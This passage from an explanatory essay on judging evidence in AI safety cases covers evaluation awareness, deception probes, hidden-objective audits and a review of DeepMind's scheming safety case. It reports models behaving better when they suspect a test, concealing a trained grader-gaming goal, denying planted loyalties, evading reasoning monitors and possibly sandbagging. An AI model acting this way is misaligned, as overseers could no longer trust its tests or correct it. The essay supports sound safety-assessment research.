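The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the sequence, but this comparison is weak because only four people completed it in one group and five in the other. The group with AI models did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the data gave an estimate that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it does not rule out that they more than doubled a beginner's chance of success on a task.

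Anthropic's planning test with Claude Opus 4 is more direct evidence than an exam but less direct than a laboratory study, because it involved people but no laboratory work. The apparent benefit of AI was much larger in the planning test than in Active Site's laboratory study, but the two studies used different people, tasks and models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

A laboratory trial is more direct than an exam, but it still tests the claim only indirectly. The participants had no wish to hurt anyone, the tasks were harmless, and a determined group might work for years rather than weeks. Trials are also slow, and developers had released stronger models by the time Active Site reported its results. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment that used benchmarks and took less than three weeks from first access to final report. It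 found mixed changes from earlier models rather than a jump in biological ability. A developer deciding whether to release a model this month can get benchmark results in time, but probably not trial results.

OpenAI has tried to find a middle ground between direct and indirect evidence. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a test in which GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. The test includes some of the planning that exams leave out, but relying on it requires two extra side claims, that skill with harmless organisms carries over to dangerous ones and that skill in the simulation carries over to real equipment.

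Trials may be most useful for checking the cheaper tests. If researchers ran both on several generations of models, they could learn how much the models' exam scores must rise before beginners using them do noticeably better in the laboratory. There has been only one large trial of this kind, so nobody can estimate this yet.

### Models that recognise a test

Observing a model in tests is the most direct way to learn how it behaves, provided it behaves the same way outside them. The shutdown program can't tell a test from an emergency if the sensor readings are the same, but a language model can often recognize a test. This is because tests tend to contain unlikely coincidences, such as a company's secret plans appearing alongside an invitation to misuse them.

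This recognition is called evaluation awareness. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was being tested and said it would prefer the researchers to be honest about it. Anthropic found such remarks in about 13% of conversations in one set of automated tests.

Some simple arithmetic shows how much this can matter. Let r be the rate at which a model misbehaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and a the share of tests it recognises. In the worst case, it behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The rate that testers observe is then

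observed rate = (1 − a) × r

If testers see misbehaviour in 0.1% of conversations and the model recognises 90% of tests, the rate in conversations it does not recognise as tests is 1%, ten times higher. A run with no misbehaviour is also weaker evidence, because only the tests that the model fails to recognise provide information. The table applies the zero-failure bound to 3,000 tests without misbehaviour.

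| Share of tests recognised | Tests that count | Upper limit on r (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 50% | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 9.5% |
| 100% | 0 | None |

Testers seldom know which row applies. They can count how often a model mentions being tested, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it, so the count is only a lower limit.

The problem worsened in 2026. Transformer reports that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessors did, so the real increase may be larger. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Astra before release, concluded that because of this awareness, the model's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether it was aligned. OpenAI's *GPT-6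 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released that November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. Mowshowitz thinks it is safe to assume that future versions will always be evaluation-aware unless OpenAI changes course. A rise between two models isn't enough to show that, but it is still bad for anyone who relies on behavioural tests, particularly as GPT-6.2 Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

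Evaluation awareness is an undercutting defeater. It weakens test results as evidence of how a model behaves in private, but does not show that the model misbehaves there. A model with good values might recognise every test and behave no differently. To learn whether recognition matters, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this in 2025, while studying a training method that reduced covert misbehaviour by the model o3 from 13% of tests to 0.4%. They found that models misbehaved less when their reasoning mentioned being tested, so they could not rule out that better recognition of tests caused part of the improvement.

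One remedy is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI's method of replaying real conversations, which Williams and colleagues described, probably gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested than an invented scenario does. The method works less well for a model that acts over many steps, because testers must then simulate the websites, files and colleagues the model would encounter, any of which may look fake.

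### Looking inside the model

Another remedy is to examine the model's internal activity, which it has less control over than its answers. This activity consists of long lists of numbers, in which researchers have found patterns that correspond to particular concepts. Such a pattern is indirect evidence about behaviour, but if it indicates that the model suspects it is being tested, it can help testers judge how much to trust the direct evidence.

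#### A hidden objective

In a 2025 study, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such methods could reveal something a model was hiding. They trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic grader used in its training, even where the grader's scoring was strange. For example, the model had learned that the grader gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate in them, so it added chocolate where it didn't belong. They also trained the model not to reveal this objective.

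Four teams then had three days to find out what was wrong with the model, without knowing what the researchers had done. The three teams that could examine the model's internal activity and training data, as well as talk to it, succeeded. The fourth, which could only talk to it, failed. This suggests that talking to a model isn't always enough to find a hidden objective, but it doesn't show how much the internal measurements helped, because the teams that had them also had the training data.

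A larger study in 2026 found less benefit from internal methods. It used AuditBench, a collection of 56 models with planted faults of 14 kinds, such as a secret loyalty to a country. The models deny these faults when asked. An AI system audited the models with different sets of tools and did best with those that questioned the model from outside in many different ways. Tools for examining the model's internals helped in some cases, but several tools that had worked well on their own did not help the auditing system find more faults.

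#### Suppressing the suspicion of a test

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity. Anthropic identified patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that seemed to represent the thought that a situation was fake or a test, weakened them, and reran some of its behavioural tests. The model misbehaved more often in some of these tests. Anthropic did not think the effect was large enough to explain the model's improvement over earlier ones, but it showed that the original scores had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

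If a commercial model like this misbehaves more after being altered, nobody knows whether it has stopped suspecting a test or the alteration has damaged its judgement. Hua and colleagues avoided this difficulty in 2025 by training a model to have a harmless habit that appeared mainly in tests. The model added certain optional labels to its code more often when it believed it was being evaluated than when it believed it was working for real users. When the researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested, it wrote code as it would for real users, even when they left in an obvious clue that this was a test. They had found the pattern to suppress in the original model, before training the habit into it, so the method did not depend on knowing the habit in advance.

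This is strong evidence that the technique can work, but weaker evidence that it works on the most capable models, whose awareness developed during ordinary training and may be spread over patterns that nobody has identified.

#### Checking the probe

A probe is a small program that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether some property, such as deception, is present. It measures the activity directly but only infers deception from it. Researchers usually build a probe from examples where they have told the model to be honest or to lie. The probe may learn to detect lying, the instruction to lie, or just talk about dishonesty. The link between its reading and the property therefore needs separate evidence, just as an oracle does in ordinary testing.

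In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a deception probe on situations that differed from its training examples, including one where a model concealed insider trading. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive answers. The researchers still judged it insufficient as a robust defence.

Deception may be rare, in which case most of the probe's alarms would be false. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive. Among 100,000 answers, the probe would catch at least 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and wrongly flag about 1,000 others, so fewer than one in ten of its alarms would be real. The probe would still be useful if people can read the flagged answers, since about 1,100 are far easier to read than 100,000.

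Anthropic has used internal signals in roughly this way. An automated system regularly sampled conversations from the training of its model Claude Mythos Preview and looked for internal patterns linked to deception, evaluation awareness and cheating on tasks, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of the model's system card.

Training can also make a probe unreliable. If developers train a model until a deception probe stops flagging deception, the model may have become more honest, or it may still deceive in a form the probe can't detect, and the probe's output no longer distinguishes between the two. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping some probes out of training, as they do with some test prompts.

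### When the indirect sign deserves more weight

SecureBio found a recent example while testing GPT-6.2 Astra. The finished product has two defences against dangerous biological requests. The model is trained to refuse them, and separate software blocks them. When SecureBio asked for help avoiding biosecurity checks, versions with all the safeguards refused every time. But an early version with the separate software turned off rarely refused. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request.

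Tests of the finished product are the most direct evidence of what users will get, and they gave a perfect result while one of the two defences was largely missing. A test of the model alone was less direct, because no user would have had access to that version, but it was better evidence of what would happen if someone got past the blocking software. The burst duct on the Nimrod that landed safely similarly showed, before anyone had died as a result, that a protection could fail.

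An indirect sign therefore deserves more weight than a direct observation when the harm is too rare to observe, or when the system may behave differently when watched. The sign also needs a known connection to the harm. Engineers understood how a fuel leak could lead to a fire. The connection between a deception probe's readings and deception is less well understood, so researchers have to establish it by testing the probe on models they already know to be deceptive.

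Evidence about process can become more important when a model recognises most of its tests, because an assessor then learns less from its good behaviour and relatively more from how the developer trained it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* points out that aircraft engines are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and that firing birds at them before release is only one step in the argument. It also matters whether a model's tests resemble situations that the developer had already trained it to handle well. OpenAI revised its GPT-6 Astra card a few days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training.

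Indirect signs are usually better for raising an alarm than for giving reassurance. A rise in leaks is a good reason to inspect the fleet even if most leaks are harmless, because an unnecessary inspection does far less harm than losing an aircraft, but a fall is a poor reason to cancel inspections, since the next fire may start in some other way. Similarly, if a probe detects deception in a model with a clean test record, the developer has good reason to delay the release and investigate. If the probe detects nothing, the developer still needs to know whether it would have detected the kind of deception that matters.

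## Weighing and combining evidence of different kinds

A deception probe that raises no alarm is reassuring only if it would probably have raised one had the model been deceptive. An assessor can judge any other evidence in the same way, by asking how much more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. This question applies equally well to a proof, a failure rate and an engineer's opinion, so an assessor can use it to compare items that the usual preferences put in different classes.

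### The likelihood ratio

If C is the claim and E the evidence, the likelihood ratio is

P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means the evidence makes no difference, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim. To update their confidence, assessors multiply the odds they gave the claim beforehand by the ratio. Confidence of 50% is odds of 1 to 1, and 90% is odds of 9 to 1.

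Suppose a developer claims that a model's safeguards stop users from getting help with cyberattacks. The model passes a public benchmark of harmful requests. It had a 90% chance of passing if the claim is true and a 60% chance if the claim is false, because the developer may have trained the model on similar requests. An expert then spends two weeks trying to get past the safeguards and reports that she found no way to do it. She had an 80% chance of reporting this if the safeguards work and a 5% chance if they don't. The first figure is below 100% because she sometimes mistakes a harmless answer for a dangerous one.

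John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim proposed a measure in 1952 that puts such comparisons on a scale from −1 to 1:

(P(E | C) − P(E | not C)) / (P(E | C) + P(E | not C))

It always ranks evidence in the same order as the likelihood ratio.

| Evidence | Probability if claim is true | Probability if claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Kemeny–Oppenheim measure | Confidence, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
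| Benchmark pass | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 60% |
| Expert's finding | 0.8 | 0.05 | 16 | 0.88 | 94% |

The expert's judgement should rank above the benchmark score here, so always ranking numbers above judgements would put the two in the wrong order.

An assessor can be highly confident after seeing weak evidence if they were already confident before it. One who started at 90% would be 93% confident after the benchmark alone, almost the same as an undecided assessor who has read the expert's report. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend in their 2022 report that assessors consider how much the evidence should change their confidence. They list several ways to measure this, including the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing used in wartime codebreaking. The measures sometimes give different results. One that John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1921 compares confidence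 after the evidence with confidence before it. By that measure, the benchmark is stronger evidence for an undecided assessor, who goes from 50% to 60%, than the expert's finding is for one who goes from 90% to 99%.

Someone also has to estimate the two probabilities. The developer could give the expert 40 models with known weaknesses and count how many she misses, but most assessors would have to guess. Bloomfield and Rushby advise against a rigid numerical pass mark and suggest trying different figures to see whether the conclusion still holds. If the expert would miss a real weakness 20% of the time instead of 5%, her likelihood ratio falls from 16 to 4, which still beats the benchmark.

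#### How doubts limit proofs and tests

A system that fails once in 100 demands has less than a one in ten trillion chance of passing 3,000 independent tests. If the test oracle were certain to work, a clean run would therefore be almost conclusive evidence that a system is more reliable than this. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle is broken and accepts every outcome, the unreliable system has at least a 1% chance of a clean run, and the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 100.

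The same reasoning applies to proof. If a bad system has a 2% chance of passing because its specification is wrong, the proof's likelihood ratio cannot exceed 50. The tests could then be the stronger evidence. If the chance of a broken oracle were 5%, the limit for the tests would be 20, and the proof could be stronger. An assessor choosing between more proof and more testing therefore needs to know whether a wrong specification or a broken oracle is more likely to let a bad system pass, and a general ranking does not include that information.

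A claim can also be false in many ways. A system that fails once in 900 demands breaks a limit of one in 1,000, but it has a 3.6% chance of passing all 3,000 tests, compared with 5% for a system exactly at the limit. Passing therefore hardly distinguishes the two. To calculate P(E | not C), an assessor has to decide how plausible each way of being false is, and careful assessors may disagree.

#### Bullet holes in returning aircraft

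The ratio also depends on the exact wording of the claim. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of American military aircraft in the Second World War. Examiners counted 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselages of damaged aircraft that had returned, and 1.11 in the engines. This was good evidence that the fuselages of those aircraft had more damage, but the military wanted to know where extra armour would save the most aircraft.

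The low count of engine hits on returning aircraft was a reason to armour the engines. If engine hits usually brought aircraft down, few aircraft with damaged engines would have returned. The statistician Abraham Wald therefore recommended putting armour where returning aircraft had the fewest holes. Bloomfield and Rushby accordingly suggest assessing how well evidence supports the useful claim, such as "this armour will save aircraft", instead of stopping at the claim about what was measured.

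### Adding a second line of evidence

Likelihood ratios multiply if the pieces of evidence are independent both when the claim is true and when it is false. The benchmark and the expert's finding would then have a combined ratio of 1.5 × 16 = 24, and an assessor who started at 50% confidence would become 96% confident.

Ten benchmarks with reworded versions of the same requests would not be independent. If a model that passes one always passes the others, the ten together have a ratio of only 1.5, because the first pass already predicts the rest. Multiplying their ratios would give 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and make them wrongly look better than the expert's 16. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend looking for evidence that, given what is already known, would still be surprising if the claim were false. After a long run of successful tests, that might be an analysis of the code.

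Multi-legged arguments support the same claim with separate lines of evidence. Bloomfield and Littlewood, in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, compare this approach with diversity in engineering, where designers use different systems so that one mistake will not disable them all.

The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor's protection software shows how hard it can be to judge whether lines of evidence are independent. The regulators relied mainly on evidence about the development process and evidence about the code, and each could reveal problems that the other missed. But if the plant's requirements had been wrong, excellent developers could have built the wrong system, and excellent analysts could have confirmed that it matched the requirements. The realistic tests that engineers ran after licensing were a better check on that kind of mistake,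 provided the testers judged success by what the plant needed.

#### How much a second line helps

Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an argument that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. The evidence was a successful proof and 4,602 tests without a failure. Their imaginary expert had doubts about the specification behind the proof and about the test oracle. To be cautious, Littlewood and Wright assumed that any program passes the proof if the specification is wrong, and that every test appears to succeed if the oracle is wrong.

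In their most encouraging example, the proof alone or the tests alone left the expert with a doubt of 12%, and the two together reduced it to 4.5%. This was a large improvement, but much smaller than multiplying 12% by 12% would suggest. That calculation gives 1.4% because it ignores the expert's initial doubt of about 20%. Either line of evidence reduced that doubt to 12%, a likelihood ratio of less than 2, and applying both ratios to the initial doubt gives a final doubt of about 7%.

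The expert did better than 7% because they thought the oracle had a 71% chance of being right if the specification was wrong, but only a 38% chance if the specification was right. The two lines of evidence therefore tended not to fail together. Littlewood and Wright expect the opposite in practice, since people who misunderstand a system when they specify it may make the same mistake when they build the oracle. The table gives their example, then the results of their formula for other beliefs with the same overall doubt about each assumption.

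| If the specification is wrong, the oracle is | Doubt with proof only | Doubt with tests only | Doubt with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More likely to be right (their example) | 12% | 12% | 4.5% |
| Equally likely to be right | 12% | 13% | 6.9% |
| Less likely to be right | 12% | 13% | 9.1% |

With the more realistic belief in the last row, adding the proof to the tests removes less than a third of the doubt. More testing would help even less. In the first row, ten times as many successful tests would still leave a doubt of about 13%, because successful tests cannot show that the oracle would detect a failure.

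An assessor cannot combine two confidence figures without knowing how their assumptions are related. Littlewood and Wright found no general rule for building a model of a combined argument from models of its parts. For example, if one company supplies the proof and another runs the tests, someone has to check whether both used the same specification.

#### When good news lowers confidence

Evidence that seems to support a claim can reduce confidence in it. Good gave an example in which we live in one of two worlds. One has 100 black ravens, no other ravens and a million other birds. The other has 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. The chance of this is about one in 10,000 in the first world and about one in 1,000 in the second. The likelihood ratio for the claim that all ravens are black is therefore about 0.1,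 so the black raven is evidence against it.

Passing tests can similarly lower confidence in a system. In one of Littlewood and Wright's examples, an expert is 99.6% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. If the specification is correct, the expert's best guess is about one failure in 2,500 demands. After the system passes all 17,921 tests, the expert's confidence falls to 66.8%.

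At the expected rate, the tests should have produced about seven failures. Seeing none would be surprising if the oracle worked but easy to explain if it were broken, so the expert's doubt about the oracle rises from 0.6% to 47%. In this example, a wrong oracle also makes a wrong specification more likely, and a system with a wrong specification is more likely to be unreliable. Testers who get an unexpectedly clean result can deliberately make the system fail and check whether the oracle detects the failure.

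A second line of evidence can also weaken an argument that was strong by itself. In another example, the expert starts with 80% confidence. A successful proof alone would raise this to 96.6%, and 10,006 successful tests alone would raise it to 99.96%. Both together would raise it to only 96.7%.

The expert in this example was almost sure that the specification was right but thought the program had only about a 1% chance of being free of faults. The proof would probably fail if the specification was right and would certainly succeed if it was wrong, so its success raised the expert's probability that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. The expert also believed that a wrong specification nearly always comes with a wrong oracle, so the tests lost much of their value.

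Littlewood and Wright doubt that a real expert would be so sure of a specification, and they do not claim that such reversals are common. They also could not find a case where a successful proof and successful tests would each have raised confidence alone, but adding the tests to the proof lowered it. Still, the examples give assessors good reason to ask whether someone should have expected a result this favourable.

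### Joining a proved system to a tested one

Proof and statistics can also support different parts of one argument. Suppose a plant has two protection systems, called channels, either of which can shut it down alone. Channel A is a complex computer system, and tests suggest it fails once in 1,000 demands. Channel B runs a very simple program that someone has proved correct. An assessor is 99% confident that B is perfect, meaning that no mistake in its design will ever make it fail in this plant. Safety engineers call such a channel "possibly perfect".

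Both channels can fail on the same demand only if A fails and B is imperfect. If p is A's failure rate and d is the doubt that B is perfect, the chance that both fail is at most

p × d = 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Showing this rate by testing alone would take 100 times as many failure-free tests as showing A's rate.

The calculation uses the probability that B is imperfect instead of B's failure rate, so it does not assume that the two channels fail independently. B is either perfect or not, whatever the demand, so A's failure on a difficult demand does not change whether B's design contains a mistake. The formula also makes the worst-case assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

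The formula applies only if the assessor's uncertainty about A is unrelated to the uncertainty about B. Suppose both channels come from the same plant requirements, which have a 1% chance of being wrong. If they are wrong, B is imperfect and A fails on 5% of demands. If they are right, B is perfect and A fails on about 0.05%. A's average failure rate is still 0.001, and the probability that B is imperfect is still 0.01. But the chance that both fail could be 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which is 50 times the 0.00001 that the formula gives by multiplying the two figures.

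Perfection in this sense also does not cover hardware failures, so engineers have to add the chance that a component fails. If both channels send their signals to the same valves, and those valves stick once in 10,000 demands, the system will fail at least that often, however good the two programs are.

The 99% is itself a judgement. The proof, the program's simplicity, a review of its specification and evidence that the installed version is the version that was proved all support it. Simplicity is valuable in a backup, such as Sizewell B's software-free protection system, largely because it makes strong confidence in the design believable.

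### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The company argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro, used internally, could not cause severe harm even if it had such goals. Its reasoning was that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and basic situational awareness (understanding its own circumstances and being able to use that knowledge), and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these.

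The company supported this with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. One stealth test checked whether a model could do something forbidden and then remove the traces. Another checked whether it could word prohibited content so that an automatic monitor missed it. In most of the awareness tests, the model could complete its task only by noticing a restriction and changing a configuration file.

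*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (April 2026) describes how six outside reviewers examined the safety case over three months, each working about one day a week. Two of them weighed the test results by asking whether each was more probable if the claim was true than if it was false. They chose from five verdicts: strong, moderate or weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

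| Claim | Reviewers' verdict |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro does worse than humans on the stealth tests | Moderate confirmation |
| It lacks the stealth of a highly skilled human | Weak confirmation |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic situational awareness | Weak confirmation |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro fails the awareness tests | Moderate confirmation |
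| It lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak confirmation |

The "moderate" verdicts mostly concern what happened in the tests. The company had tested mainly the model itself, usually in single sessions. To draw conclusions about the model in use, an assessor also has to believe that better tools, stored memories or information from colleagues would not supply what the model lacked.

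The most informative stealth tests were the ones on removing traces and avoiding the monitor, because a stealthy model should have done better on them. A test of long-term rule-breaking was weaker evidence, because a model could fail it through bad planning. In another test, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time, but this could reflect the models' persuasiveness or the people's lack of time as much as stealth.

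#### Why the reviewers gave no total

The reviewers declined to publish numerical likelihoods because the estimates they needed were highly subjective and the tests overlapped. The main disagreements were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would hold outside the tests.

The awareness tests show how much a combined likelihood ratio could depend on how reviewers count overlapping tests. Nine of the eleven tests used variations of the configuration-file problem, so the reviewers counted only about three distinct tests. Suppose a model without situational awareness fails each test 95% of the time, while a model with it fails 50% of the time for other reasons, such as poor use of tools. Each failure then has a likelihood ratio of 1.9. Eleven independent failures would have a combined ratio of about 1,165, but three would have a ratio of about 7.

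The two reviewers found the process valuable but its outputs "not directly useful". A developer can't work out what to change from a verdict of "weak confirmation". But to reach that verdict, the reviewers had to look for other explanations of each result, and these suggest improvements. If a model may have failed because it uses tools badly, the developer can test its tool use separately. If nine tests repeat one idea, the developer can replace some of them.

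#### Two missing abilities, one shared doubt

In one respect, the safety case is like a plant with two protection systems. If severe harm requires two abilities and the model is judged to lack both, the argument still holds if that judgement is wrong about one of them. An assessor who is 90% sure that each ability is missing might conclude that there is only a 1% chance that the model has both.

But both sets of tests depend on the model trying its best. A model that recognised the tests could deliberately do badly on all of them, which researchers call sandbagging. The company acknowledged this, but the reviewers found no argument that ruled it out. The doubts about stealth and awareness are therefore connected, like the doubts about two channels built from the same requirements, so the true figure could be much closer to 10% than to 1%.

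The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires both abilities. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in July 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. Neither required stealth. The CrowdStrike example is a strong counterexample to the safety case's main claim, which covers all severe harm from a misaligned model. It is a weaker one to the narrower claim about scheming that the company's text mostly discusses, because nobody at CrowdStrike was pursuing a hidden goal. Knight Capital's loss also falls below the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, which was $1 billion, 100 deaths or thousands of casualties.

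Google DeepMind had already identified many of the weaknesses the reviewers listed, including the small number of human participants it used for comparison. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had relied on the case to approve the model or had published it as exploratory research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a deployment decision. An argument can be useful research and still be too weak to justify giving a model access to important systems.

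### Evidence from the whole life of a system

One of the reviewers' broader objections was that the case relied almost entirely on tests of the model's behaviour. They also wanted evidence about the company, such as how it controls changes to the model and who has the authority to stop a release.

Researchers at the University of York made a similar criticism of safety cases for advanced AI in general in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, published in March 2026. They object that these cases typically argue that a model is safe because developers found nothing wrong before release. In their view, a case should begin when development does and continue until the developer retires the system. They outline how such a case would address two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, using evidence from development, deployment and later monitoring for each. They also think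 a company's safety culture may matter more as systems become more capable and harder to understand, and they criticise other researchers' suggestion that arguments about culture matter only for less capable systems.

The York researchers acknowledge that some of the work they criticise partly anticipated their argument. Clymer and colleagues, who wrote an influential early paper on AI safety cases, had said that their framework could be adapted to decisions about whether to continue training. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objects more fundamentally that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. The York researchers reply that a properly made safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development.

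The two groups agree that tests before release are not enough. However, both draw on the same tradition of safety engineering, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it independently.

Evidence from development is also worth adding only if it has a good likelihood ratio. Training records may be just as tidy for a model that secretly schemes as for one that doesn't, so tidy records barely affect a claim about scheming. But if a developer removed material about dangerous viruses from the training data, and a comparison model trained with that material knows much more about them, the removal is useful evidence that the released model lacks the knowledge.

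#### York's BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) offers a structure for combining such varied evidence. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The top part of the argument concerns ethics, including who benefits from the system and who bears the risk. The part below it concerns the whole system, including its equipment and the people who use it. Arguments about the AI models support this second part.

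Habli and colleagues give the example of a satellite that uses a neural network to detect wildfires. The hazard is that firefighters miss a fire, so the system must identify 95% of the active fires within the area it photographs. Test results from the network are direct evidence for part of that requirement. A separate "confidence argument" contains the evidence that the engineers have thought of all the important hazards, and it is linked to the exact point in the main argument that it supports. If someone later discovers that the search for hazards was careless, an assessor can see which conclusions are in doubt without rejecting the network's test results.

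The structure of a BIG argument does not show how much each piece of evidence should count. The argument could be complete even if every piece had a likelihood ratio close to 1. But the structure does encourage engineers to look outside the AI model for ways to make the whole system safer.

For example, a drone might use AI to keep itself stable, with a separate monitor that blocks sudden large changes to its propellers. Habli and colleagues point out that such a monitor can reduce what engineers need to prove about the AI. If the monitor is simple enough to verify, engineers can combine a proof about it with test results for the AI, much as they would for a plant with a possibly perfect channel. The approach is harder to use with a network that identifies objects in pictures, because to check whether the network has missed a pedestrian, the monitor would need another reliable way to detect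 pedestrians.
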